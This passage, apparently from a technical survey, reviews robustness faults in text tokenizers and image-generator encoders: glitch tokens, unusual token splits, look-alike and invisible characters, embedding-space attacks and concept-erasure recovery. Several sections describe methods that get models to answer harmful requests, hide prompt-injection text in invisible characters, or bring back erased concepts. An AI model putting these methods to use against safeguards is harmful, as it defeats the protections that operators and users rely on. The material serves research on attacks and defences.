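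They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 failed to repeat. That left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 or so led to stalling, unrelated words or, in GPT-3's case, insults.

Readers commenting on the post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, one number per comment. According to Willison, one member, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times. Willison reported in June 2023 that GPT-4 still misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The most likely explanation is that the data used to build the tokenizer included the forum and that OpenAI filtered such comments out before training the models.

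### Finding glitch tokens from the weights

Asking a model about every token is slow. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for traces that missing training leaves in the embeddings. A token that is absent from a training step contributes nothing to the error, so its input row $E_i$ gets no gradient. If the developer applies weight decay to the table, the only change is a slight shrinkage,

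$$E_i\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,E_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, an unused row keeps only about 5 percent of its length after 100,000 steps. A very short row is therefore suspicious.

The output matrix, which turns the model's last vector $h$ into a score for every token, behaves differently. The final softmax gives each token some probability $p_i$ at every step, and whenever token $i$ is not the right answer, the gradient for its output row is $p_i h$. Training then pushes that row away from $h$. An unused token is never the right answer, so it gets only pushes of this sort, and all unused tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the output rows of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference $u_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They measured how far each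 output row $u_i$ pointed away from it:

$$C_i=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_{\mathrm{ref}}\|}.$$

A value near zero makes a token suspect. They ranked tokens by this value in models that use one matrix for both input and output. In other models, they ranked tokens by the length of each token's row in the input matrix.

To check the suspect tokens, they took the top 2 percent of each ranking and tested them with prompts that make the model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 percent for every prompt. The 2 percent cut-off misses few of these tokens. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of the open model OLMo v1.7, they confirmed 191, and 175 of those were in the top 2 percent.

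| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | built for GPT-2 | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built from the model's own training data | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 556 / 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 |

Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of a vocabulary. GPT-NeoX had very few, while OLMo, which uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, had many more. GPT-J had three times as many as GPT-2 XL. These comparisons suggest that the main cause is a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's, though model size and other aspects of training also matter. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma had 3,161 confirmed tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter version, which has the same vocabulary,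 had only 800.

A single document can be enough to create a glitch token. Land and Bartolo traced several of the long, useless tokens of StarCoder2, a programming model, to one file in its tokenizer's published training data. The file repeated placeholder Latin to demonstrate very long variable names in Java.

### Glitch tokens in newer models

Developers often reuse tokenizers, so an open model can expose weak points in a closed one. OpenAI states that its open gpt-oss models extend the tokenizer of GPT-4o and o4-mini. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, searched the gpt-oss embeddings for suspect tokens and tested them on GPT-5, which has the same basic vocabulary. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 instead produced a Malayalam word with a related meaning, "people".

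About 936 rows in gpt-oss were very short, but nearly all belonged to reserved tokens and single bytes. Many of the troublesome strings, including Chinese spam phrases, had unusually long rows, so a search for short rows misses them. Finke did not find a full explanation for their length.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test so far in *GlitchPatch*, covering every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and each model failed at least one task on between 11.9 and 19.5 percent of tokens. These rates do not mean that glitch tokens have become more common since 2024, because a model can know a word and still miscount its letters. The models failed only the counting task on 15 to 29 percent of the failing tokens.

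The repairs they tried give more evidence about the cause. They first deleted the merge rules that create the failing tokens, so that the tokenizer would output smaller pieces. This fixed 37 percent of the failures in Llama 3.1 8B and 41 percent in Qwen3.8, but it also broke good tokens that depended on the same rules, and the overall failure rate went up. For instance, without "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure".

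GlitchPatch replaces only the failing token's ID with whichever sequence of smaller tokens works best in tests, without changing the tokenizer or the model's weights. It fixed 85 percent of the failures on average. On separate tasks of answering questions about the strings these tokens represent, copying them and completing code, accuracy rose from 45 to 68 percent. Evidently, most of the network can handle these strings, and the fault lies largely in their token embeddings.

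The effect on safety is less clear. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent. With GlitchPatch, which left the wording identical, they gave unsafe answers to 6.1 percent. A team with some of the same members had earlier reported, in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), an average unsafe rate of 96.36 percent before editing the embeddings and 2.87 percent after. The large gap between the two studies' starting rates suggests that the result depends heavily on how the tokens are used and which requests and models are tested.

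Reports about closed models also need some care. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes an unfinished request made of ordinary words, which Claude Opus 5 seems to continue as though it were writing the user's part. *GlitchPatch* cites this report as a sign that the problem persists, but the cause is probably not an untrained token.

### One string, many splits

A model can receive even well-trained tokens in an unfamiliar combination. A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, although its vocabulary usually allows other splits. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin".

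Suppose a small vocabulary contains "enguin", "peng", "uin" and every single letter. It allows five splits:

- p + enguin
- peng + uin
- peng + u + i + n
- p + e + n + g + uin
- p + e + n + g + u + i + n

All five splits decode to the same word, but each gives the model a different list of embeddings. A text of 20 such words can be split in $5^{20}$ ways, or about 95 trillion, and ordinary training uses one of them.

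Geh and colleagues measured how well models understand text that is split into tokens in an unusual way. They gave 15 multiple-choice questions to three open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. For each question, they grouped the splits by how many of their tokens do not appear in the usual split, and drew 128 splits at random from each group. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits became less usual.

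Refusals were more fragile. Models tended to comply least with a harmful request when it was split into tokens the usual way. In Llama 3, compliance rose and then fell as the splits moved further from the usual one, plausibly because the most distant splits left too little of the meaning for a useful answer. When Geh and colleagues searched for effective splits instead of drawing them at random, the average compliance score (from 0 to 1) on one set of harmful requests rose from about 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.28.

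Their explanation is that a model learns what words mean from an enormous amount of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, all split into tokens in the usual way, so its understanding carries over to new splits better than its refusals do. Such an attack requires feeding token numbers to the model directly. Anyone who runs an open model can do that, but a chat service applies its own tokenizer to whatever the user types. Its users can still cause a different split by misspelling a word or adding a space, but this also changes the text.

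*Broken Tokens* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tolerate unusual token splits fairly well in harmless use. On 20 benchmarks with random splits, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93 percent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88 percent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73 percent. With every word split into single characters, they kept 91, 79 and 62 percent.

This tolerance appears when developers train a model to follow instructions. Before that stage, models given questions split into single characters wrote garbled answers with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues think the models treat a strange split as a misspelling. A model trained only to continue text continues the misspelling, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

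A tokenizer's usual split is not always the best one. Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

Results in English overstate how well models handle non-standard token splits. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages. Random splits lowered average scores by 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 percent for Qwen3 8B and 10 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Losses were largest in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Fine-tuning on varied splits reduced the losses, even when the training text was only in English.

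*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a Llama model of about a billion parameters. On tasks about the letters in words, random splits of the text into tokens cut the model's accuracy by 29.8 percent. After fine-tuning on varied splits, its accuracy hardly changed with the split, and it did no worse on normal input. The sensitivity therefore comes mainly from training on a single split. However, the protection depended on the sampling method used in fine-tuning. A method that favoured some splits over others protected well against random splits but much less well against the worst splits a search could find. No training run can include more than a tiny fraction of the possible splits.

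### Characters that look alike or cannot be seen

Two texts that look identical on a screen can produce different tokens because a tokenizer works on character codes. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts, but UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, encodes the Latin letter as the single byte 97 and the Cyrillic one as the pair 208 and 176. Putting the Cyrillic letter into an English word makes the tokenizer split the word into different, usually rarer pieces. A zero-width space is invisible but adds three bytes to the text.

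These differences can mislead a person, a filter or the model. A filter that searches for a forbidden word misses the version with the foreign letter, though the model may still interpret it correctly, much as it handles an unusual split. Invisible characters can carry a message that a person approving a document does not see, which makes them useful for prompt injection. The model itself may also fail. Boucher and colleagues showed in 2021 that one invisible or look-alike character could noticeably worsen the output of commercial and open language systems, and that three could break most of the systems they tested.

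Some of these characters are also glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins's list includes the zero-width space and an invisible mark that sets the direction of writing. Land and Bartolo found that every ASCII control character in GPT-2 except the line break seemed untrained, even the tab. In Cohere's Command R, they found tokens made of pieces of the English flag emoji and the invisible "tag" characters that follow it. They traced these tokens to a program that converted pictures of flags into emoji when preparing Wikipedia pages for training.

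Software can replace look-alike letters and delete invisible characters before the text reaches the tokenizer, so much of this is a deployment fault. But applying these changes to all text would damage legitimate writing, because Russian needs its Cyrillic letters, and some emoji and several scripts need invisible joining characters.

### The space between tokens

The embedding table of Llama 3 8B has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each. Text can therefore give the first layer only 128,256 different vectors, but the layer accepts any vector of that length. Grouping vectors by the sign of each number gives $2^{4096}$ regions, or about $10^{1233}$, and the vocabulary can occupy at most 128,256 of them. Training on text does not directly teach the model what to do in the rest.

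An attacker with a model's weights can search the embedding space with the same gradient methods that work on images, because embeddings, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues attacked open chat models this way by putting freely chosen vectors in the input. Their attacks overcame the models' refusals more efficiently than attacks limited to real tokens, and also recovered information from models that had been trained to forget it.

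Such results overstate the risk to a model that outsiders reach only through text. Most of the embedding space matches no token, so when Rumbelow and Watkins used gradients to find prompts for GPT-2, they had to keep pulling the search back towards real tokens. Suppose, in one dimension, that the only tokens lie at 0 and 1 and the model misbehaves between 0.3 and 0.45. A search over all numbers finds the fault immediately, but no text can trigger it, and rounding 0.4 to the nearest token gives a harmless 0. Attackers limited to text have to search over swaps of whole tokens, which is much harder.

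An attacker who has the weights has other options, such as fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing, so arbitrary embeddings are most informative as a worst case. If no vector within some distance of a prompt's embeddings causes a harmful answer, then no token within that distance does either. But a successful attack using vectors that match no token doesn't show that any text would work. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues applied this idea by training models against changes to the embeddings, which take little compute to find, and the models also became more resistant to attacks made of ordinary tokens.

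### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A model could take the bytes of the text as input instead of using a learned vocabulary. Its embedding table would then need only 256 rows. Thirteen of them would stay untrained because valid UTF-8 text never contains those byte values, but the others would get plenty of training. Each string also has exactly one byte sequence, so there are no alternative ways to split it.

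This rules out the two faults by construction, and there is some experimental evidence of a wider benefit. Xue and colleagues reported that their byte-level model, ByT5, handled noisy spelling much better than a comparable token-based model. Switching an existing model to bytes is less effective. When Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with its single characters or bytes, they repaired only 48 to 54 percent of the failures in three models, even with no limit on length. Those models had learned from longer tokens, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on bytes from the start.

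The main obstacle to using bytes instead of tokens is the extra computation. If an average token covers four bytes, the same text makes a sequence four times as long, and standard attention computes 16 times as many scores. In 2024, Land and Bartolo mentioned designs that reduce this computation, such as those with special layers at the beginning and end of the network, but noted that few developers had adopted them. All ten models in *GlitchPatch*, which date from 2024 to 2026, still use byte-pair encoding.

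Processing text as bytes does not protect a model against look-alike characters, because similar-looking Latin and Cyrillic letters have different bytes. A zero-width space still reaches the model as the bytes 226, 128 and 139. Someone with access to the weights can also still replace the 256 learned byte embeddings with any other vectors.

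## Text encoders in image generators (since 2023)

Image generators also start from tokens and an embedding table, but a text encoder processes the token embeddings before they reach the denoiser. Stable Diffusion's developers kept CLIP's text encoder frozen while they trained the denoiser. The encoder turns a prompt into one vector per token position, up to 77 in total. If $c$ holds these vectors, each cross-attention layer of the denoiser computes its keys as $cW_K$ and its values as $cW_V$.

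The encoder runs once per image, and the denoiser reuses its output $c$ at every step. Newer diffusion transformers alter the text vectors from layer to layer, but each step starts again from the same $c$. An error in $c$ therefore pushes every step in the same direction. If each of 50 steps adds the same small error, the total is 50 times that error, whereas 50 independent random errors of that size would typically add up to about √50, or 7, times. This is a rough estimate, because real denoisers respond differently at different steps. Guidance further amplifies the prompt's effect, including the effect of any error in $c$.

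Reusing a public encoder also helps attackers. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) assume an attacker who has the encoder's weights but no access to the denoiser or decoder. This assumption is realistic when the encoder is free to download.

### What CLIP's training rewards

CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions. Its text encoder $f$ and image encoder $g$ each produce a single summary vector, and training raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to all other pairings in the batch. For picture $x_i$ with caption $S_i$, the loss is

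$$-\log\frac{e^{f(S_i)^\top g(x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f(S_j)^\top g(x_i)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling factor, and a matching term compares each caption with all the pictures. Suppose the picture shows a horse chasing a dog through snow and the other captions in the batch describe kitchens and aeroplanes. The words "horse", "dog" and "snow" are enough to pick out the right caption. An encoder that ignored who was chasing whom would lose almost nothing, because a caption with the roles reversed would hardly ever turn up in the same batch.

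CLIP's embeddings link words to visual content well but represent sentence structure poorly. According to evidence reviewed in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025), models of this type score only slightly above chance on Winoground, a test whose paired captions use the same words in different orders, and are unreliable on negation, counting and spatial relations. Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that no single shared space for text and images can faithfully represent more than one of four things: basic descriptions, which attribute belongs to which object, spatial relations and negation. If they are right, this part of the weakness is architectural, and training on more captions will not fix it.

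In their own experiment, Tran and Rossetto measured the opposite fault, sensitivity to changes that should not matter. They used 190 search queries to rank about a million video frames, then altered each query and compared the rankings. Even adding a full stop changed the results. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the rankings more than punctuation and capital letters did, but they also moved the query's embedding further. Relative to that movement, punctuation and capital letters had the largest effect. Because this was a retrieval task, it shows how the encoder behaves but not how much these changes would affect a generated image.

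### Five added characters

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, attacked a generator without running it. They appended a five-character "word" to a prompt $x$ and searched for the version $x'$ whose embedding was least similar to the original:

$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

The search needs only the CLIP text encoder. An earlier attack had needed about 10,000 queries to the generator for each prompt.

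They generated ten images for each of 20 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the original prompt and the image. The average score was 0.277 without an attack, 0.271 with five random characters, and 0.203 with the best of three search methods. The search method's drop was about 12 times as large as the drop from random characters.

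One result suggests that the effect of an added string is hard to guess from its text. When Zhuang and colleagues added a string to a prompt about a bicycle against a brick wall, the model produced pictures of robots. They suspected that "wall" had combined with a letter in the string to suggest the film *WALL-E*. But adding only that letter, or the film's name without its hyphen, barely changed the CLIP score, which was 0.297 and 0.291 respectively, compared with 0.293 for the plain prompt. The original string lowered it to 0.217.

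They also aimed the attack at one object in a scene. They first identified which numbers in the embedding consistently changed when they removed a phrase such as "a young man", then restricted the search to those numbers. The score for the targeted object fell from 0.229 to 0.186, and in their examples the rest of the scene mostly remained.

The study was small and tested only one generator. A five-character change is also larger than it sounds, since an unfamiliar string can break into several tokens and many of the prompts had fewer than ten words. Still, the search never used the denoiser, so the encoder's sensitivity must have been enough to cause the failures.

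### Encoder or denoiser

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, attacked the whole generation process. They altered prompts with plausible human mistakes, such as typing errors, look-alike characters and words spelled as they sound, and kept the versions that most changed the generated images. On one set of prompts averaging about ten words, roughly three typing edits lowered the CLIP score (here multiplied by 100) from 27.6 to 23.2. Human raters judged the attack successful for 84 percent of the prompts counted, which excluded those for which the altered version had matched better.

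Gao and colleagues then compared an attack on the encoder alone with an attack on the diffusion process, designed to change the images without changing the encoder's summary vector. For each, they plotted the match between image and original prompt against the similarity between the original and altered prompts. With typing errors, the slope was 0.21 for the encoder attack and 0.46 for the diffusion attack. For the same loss of similarity between prompts, the diffusion attack thus made the images drift about twice as far from the original prompt. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because these slopes differ by 0.25, while the paper elsewhere gives 0.15 as the largest difference.

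The second attack explicitly rewards altered prompts that are similar to the originals according to CLIP but produce different images, so it should find a steeper slope if such prompts exist. The result therefore partly reflects the attack's design, but it is informative because it shows that such prompts exist.

These prompts cannot bypass the encoder, since the denoiser receives only the encoder's output. One explanation is that prompt similarity compares summary vectors, while the denoiser uses the vectors at every position. Two prompts can have nearly the same summary and differ in the details. Another is that the denoiser reacts much more strongly to some changes in $c$ than to others. For small changes,

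$$\|\Delta\,\text{image}\|\lesssim K\,\|\Delta c\| ,$$

where $K$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the whole denoising process. Zhuang and colleagues searched for a large $\Delta c$ without considering $K$. Gao and colleagues' second attack looked for a small change in the summary vector that the later stages would magnify. Taken together, the studies place the weakness in the connection between two separately trained networks. The encoder moves too far for trivial edits, and the denoiser treats every movement as meaningful. Repairing the encoder should therefore help, but only with part of the problem.

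### Hardening the encoder

Defences against small spelling changes were still largely unexplored when Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024. A year later, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, introduced LEAF, a way to fine-tune CLIP's text encoder so that small edits to a text barely move its embedding. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \max_{S_i':\,d(S_i,S_i')\le k}\big\|f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\|^2 ,$$

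where $f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is the original encoder, $f_\theta$ the new one, and $d$ counts inserted, deleted or replaced characters. They trained with $k=1$. The new encoder has to give a misspelled caption the embedding that the old encoder gave the correct one. Because embeddings of correct text should stay where they were, the new encoder can replace the old one in a finished generator without retraining the denoiser.

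Adversarial training requires an attack on every caption at every training step. LEAF tests a fixed number of positions and then a fixed number of characters at the most damaging position, so a GPU can process a whole batch at once. An attack on 128 captions took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15 and 118 seconds for two versions of an earlier method that produced almost the same robustness. Training took 30 passes through 80,000 captions on a single A100 GPU.

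Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured accuracy by having CLIP sort news items into four topics. CLIP chose the topic whose example picture had the embedding most similar to the item's. Accuracy under the most damaging one-character change rose from 44.5 to about 63 percent, while accuracy on unaltered text fell from 78.7 to 78.0 percent. The drop was slightly larger for classifying photographs, from 74.7 to 72.6 percent.

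They also barred edits that create new English words, a rule they took from Chanakya and colleagues. Without it, an attack could turn "bear" into "beer", and a generator that drew beer would be following the prompt correctly. Gao and colleagues had no such rule, and one of their examples turns "red" into "read", so they may have counted some correct responses to a changed prompt as successful attacks.

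The next table gives CLIP scores, multiplied by 100, for images made from captions of everyday scenes. SDXL is a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5. It has two CLIP encoders, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced both.

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
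| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

The images improved much less than the embeddings. After one change to a prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the similarity between the original and altered prompts was 0.56 with the old encoder and 0.87 with LEAF, but the image scores differed by only 0.5. The score fell about two and a half times as much per unit of lost similarity with LEAF as with the old encoder. The two encoders' similarities may not be on quite the same scale, but this is what one would expect if much of the damage comes from details that the summary vector misses or from a denoiser that magnifies small differences.

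Like Zhuang and colleagues' attacks, these targeted only the encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test LEAF against an attack that optimises the images directly, which would probably be harder to resist. They also left out whole-word substitutions. In Tran and Rossetto's retrieval test, a LEAF encoder's rankings were among the least affected by changes to punctuation and spelling, but paraphrases still altered them.

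### T5 and language models as encoders

Most newer generators no longer rely on CLIP alone and often combine it with T5. *oboro* (2025), which presents a generator trained on limited data, attributes this pairing to T5's better handling of spatial relations and of text that should appear in the picture. The encoder's effect is hard to judge by comparing finished products, because they also differ in many other ways.

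In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared 12 text encoders by training 27 image generators with the same denoiser design, images and training schedule. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, scored how well the images matched 1,600 prompts. Generators using CLIP averaged 0.622, and those using T5 averaged 0.741. The language model Mistral 7B reached only 0.675 when the denoiser received its last layer's output, as is usual, but 0.769 when the denoiser received a normalised average over all layers. With the same averaging, a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned to produce embeddings had the highest score, 0.789. On prompts with negation, CLIP scored 0.480, T5 0.599 and this Gemma model 0.712.

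CLIP was at a disadvantage because the version tested had 354 million parameters, while T5 had 4.7 billion and Gemma had 9 billion. Its 77-token limit also left little room for the test's long, detailed prompts. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from contrastive training and how much from size.

It also measures how well generators follow prompts rather than how well they resist attacks, and no equally controlled comparison of resistance seems to exist. The indirect evidence is mildly encouraging. One of Tran and Rossetto's encoders, built on Llama 3 8B, tolerated punctuation and paraphrases better than most but did badly on queries cut down to keywords. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applied ordinary rewordings and errors to the prompts of several generators, and the average CLIP score of FLUX-1.1-Pro fell only from 32.05 to 32.00. An average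 over untargeted changes is weak evidence about the worst case, as the 0.271 for random characters in the pilot study illustrates. A generator that uses a language model as its encoder also inherits that model's tokenizer and may inherit its glitch tokens.

### Removed concepts that remain reachable

Developers sometimes try to make a trained generator unable to draw a concept, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a trademarked character. Filtering the training images and retraining is expensive, so they edit the model instead. Many methods change cross-attention, because the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ determine how words affect the image, as *TRACE* (2025) explains. The edit makes the concept's embedding act like that of a neutral word. The rest of the denoiser, which learned to draw the concept, may hardly change.

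Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with the concept at (1, 0) and the neutral word at (0.5, 0.5). A linear edit makes the model treat (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The embedding (2, −1) is twice the concept minus (0, 1), so the edited model treats it as 2 × (0.5, 0.5) − (0, 1) = (1, 0) and draws the concept. The edit has changed which embedding produces the concept, but the model can still draw it. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves far more room for such alternatives, although ordinary text may not produce any of them.

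In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven editing methods for removing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. They tried ordinary prompts, prompts found by an adversarial search, and embeddings learned to bring the concept back. For six of the methods, the table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed concept and, in the last column, how often it recognised unrelated concepts that should have survived.

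| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Learned embeddings | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

To remove a concept from an image generator, UCE and ESD-x change only cross-attention, while ESD-u fine-tunes the denoiser more broadly. Gradient ascent trains the denoiser to make the concept unlikely, and STEREO searches for adversarial prompts during removal. RECE repeatedly searches for embeddings that bring the concept back and removes them, but a new search still succeeded in 58 percent of cases.

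A learned embedding might carry a description of the concept into the model, in which case success would not prove that the model had retained any knowledge of it. The low figures for STEREO and gradient ascent are evidence against this, since the same procedure failed on those models. But those two methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so their models may have become worse at generating images in general. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) likewise found that removal methods harm other concepts and image quality.

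An erased concept can be recovered through a partly denoised image as well as through text prompts. Lu and colleagues had the original model perform the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model perform the rest. A classifier then recognised the concept in 62.1 percent of images from models edited with UCE and 21.2 percent with STEREO, but only 3.2 percent with gradient ascent.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in the denoiser that responded to a concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 but had weakened after the model was edited to erase it. They then added the original response to the edited model's activations as a fixed direction, leaving its weights and the test prompts unchanged. Across six editing methods and 13 concepts, objects and nudity often returned. After erasure with UCE, a detector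 found cats in 76 percent of the images and bicycles in all of them, while random directions of matched strength usually had little effect. Most styles and copyrighted characters did not return. Monet's style returned in none of the images with any method, and Pikachu in at most 25 percent.

A concept that does not return may still be in the model, because another direction or strength might have recovered it. Some images counted as detections contained only the concept's texture or parts of it, so a detection does not always mean full recovery. For each case, the published rates use the stronger result from two ways of choosing layers, so they are probably somewhat high.

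How much this matters depends on what a user controls. Anyone who downloads an edited model can supply learned embeddings, alter activations or retrain it. A customer of an online service can usually send only text, so adversarial prompts are the more relevant test for those services. With UCE, even these prompts brought the concept back about six times as often as ordinary prompts did.

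## Which part of an image diffusion model fails (since 2023)

When an image generator edits a picture, it takes both the picture and a prompt as input, and small changes to the picture's pixels can spoil the result. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who want to protect photographs and art. Before publishing a picture, they add a slight alteration, called a protective perturbation, hoping that a diffusion model will then fail to edit the picture or imitate its style. These perturbations are usually computed with PGD within a perturbation budget, so they expose weaknesses in the model just as hostile perturbations would.

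The image encoder was an obvious target. It and the decoder form a variational autoencoder, a type of network that researchers had attacked before latent diffusion existed. In 2016, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle made small changes to a picture that caused an autoencoder to reconstruct something close to a different picture they had chosen. Kos, Fischer and Song published more attacks of this kind in 2017.

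PhotoGuard, which Salman and colleagues presented in 2023, brought the idea to Stable Diffusion. Its cheaper version moves a photograph's latent towards the latent of a plain grey image. Glaze, which Shan and colleagues built for artists in the same year, moves the latent of an artwork towards a different style. If $E$ is the encoder, $x'$ the altered picture and $y$ the target, both methods reduce

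$$\|E(x')-E(y)\|^2 .$$

A second group of methods targets the denoiser (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*). AdvDM, by Liang and colleagues, alters the image to increase the noise-prediction error that the denoiser was trained to minimise.

Researchers usually test both groups with SDEdit, a simple editing method that encodes the photograph, adds noise up to an intermediate step, and runs the denoiser from there under a new prompt. Because the result depends on both the encoder and the denoiser, researchers cannot tell from a ruined edit which of them failed.

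### The dispute over the encoder

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, attributed most of the vulnerability to the denoiser. They attacked eight parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 one at a time. For each part, they searched for the pixel changes that moved its output furthest from its output for the original photograph. They then edited 100 photographs with five prompts each and measured the CLIP score between each edited image and its prompt, multiplied by 100. The table leaves out two small layers next to the encoder and decoder.

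| Part attacked | CLIP score of the edited image |
|---|---|
| None | 34.74 |
| None, but with random noise on the photograph | 34.18 |
| Image encoder | 33.82 |
| Denoiser, cross-attention | 34.48 |
| Denoiser, self-attention | 32.37 |
| Denoiser, feed-forward layers | 31.72 |
| Denoiser, convolutional blocks | 29.89 |
| Decoder | 34.14 |

Attacking the convolutional blocks lowered the score by 4.85 points, while attacking the encoder lowered it by only 0.92. In inpainting, however, where the model redraws only part of a photograph, attacking the encoder lowered the CLIP score slightly more than attacking the convolutional blocks did.

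All these searches changed pixels, so every perturbation went through the encoder before it reached the denoiser. If the encoder enlarges a change tenfold and the denoiser then halves it, a pixel change of 0.02 becomes 0.2 in the latent and 0.1 in the output. A search aimed at the denoiser succeeds, and the table lists the denoiser as weak even though it reduced the disturbance.

Xue and colleagues argued that Stable Diffusion's encoder amplifies small changes to an image. They compared the largest change in the latent with the largest change in the pixels, after putting both on a comparable scale. With AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, which combines the two approaches, the latent changed far more than the pixels, up to ten times as much. They also encoded altered pictures and decoded them without running the denoiser. The reconstructions already showed the blur, garish colours or target pattern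 that appeared in the edited images.

Their third test bypassed the encoder. They ran PGD directly on the latent, with nearly ten times the budget they allowed for pixels, and the denoiser's noise predictions remained reasonable.

By the chain rule, the gradient that guides AdvDM is a product of three factors: the error in the predicted noise, the denoiser's derivatives, and the encoder's derivatives. Xue and colleagues left out the middle factor, which takes by far the most computation. The search then took about half the time and memory, and the perturbations were no weaker. This is some evidence that the attack does not depend on finding the denoiser's most sensitive directions, since the shortened gradient ignores how the denoiser responds to its input.

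Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, later repeated the latent test on fine-tuning, in which people train Stable Diffusion on a few photographs of a person so that it learns to draw that person. When Yang and colleagues attacked the latents used for fine-tuning instead of the photographs, the resulting model drew images that hardly differed from the pictures those latents encoded. The experiment was small, but as in the earlier one, PGD achieved much less without the encoder's gradients.

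The table may also compare a good attack on the denoiser with a poor one on the encoder. The encoder attack scored only slightly better than random noise, which scored 34.18, and did slightly worse than random noise on structural similarity to the normal edit. It tried only to move the latent away from its original position, whereas PhotoGuard steers the latent towards a chosen target.

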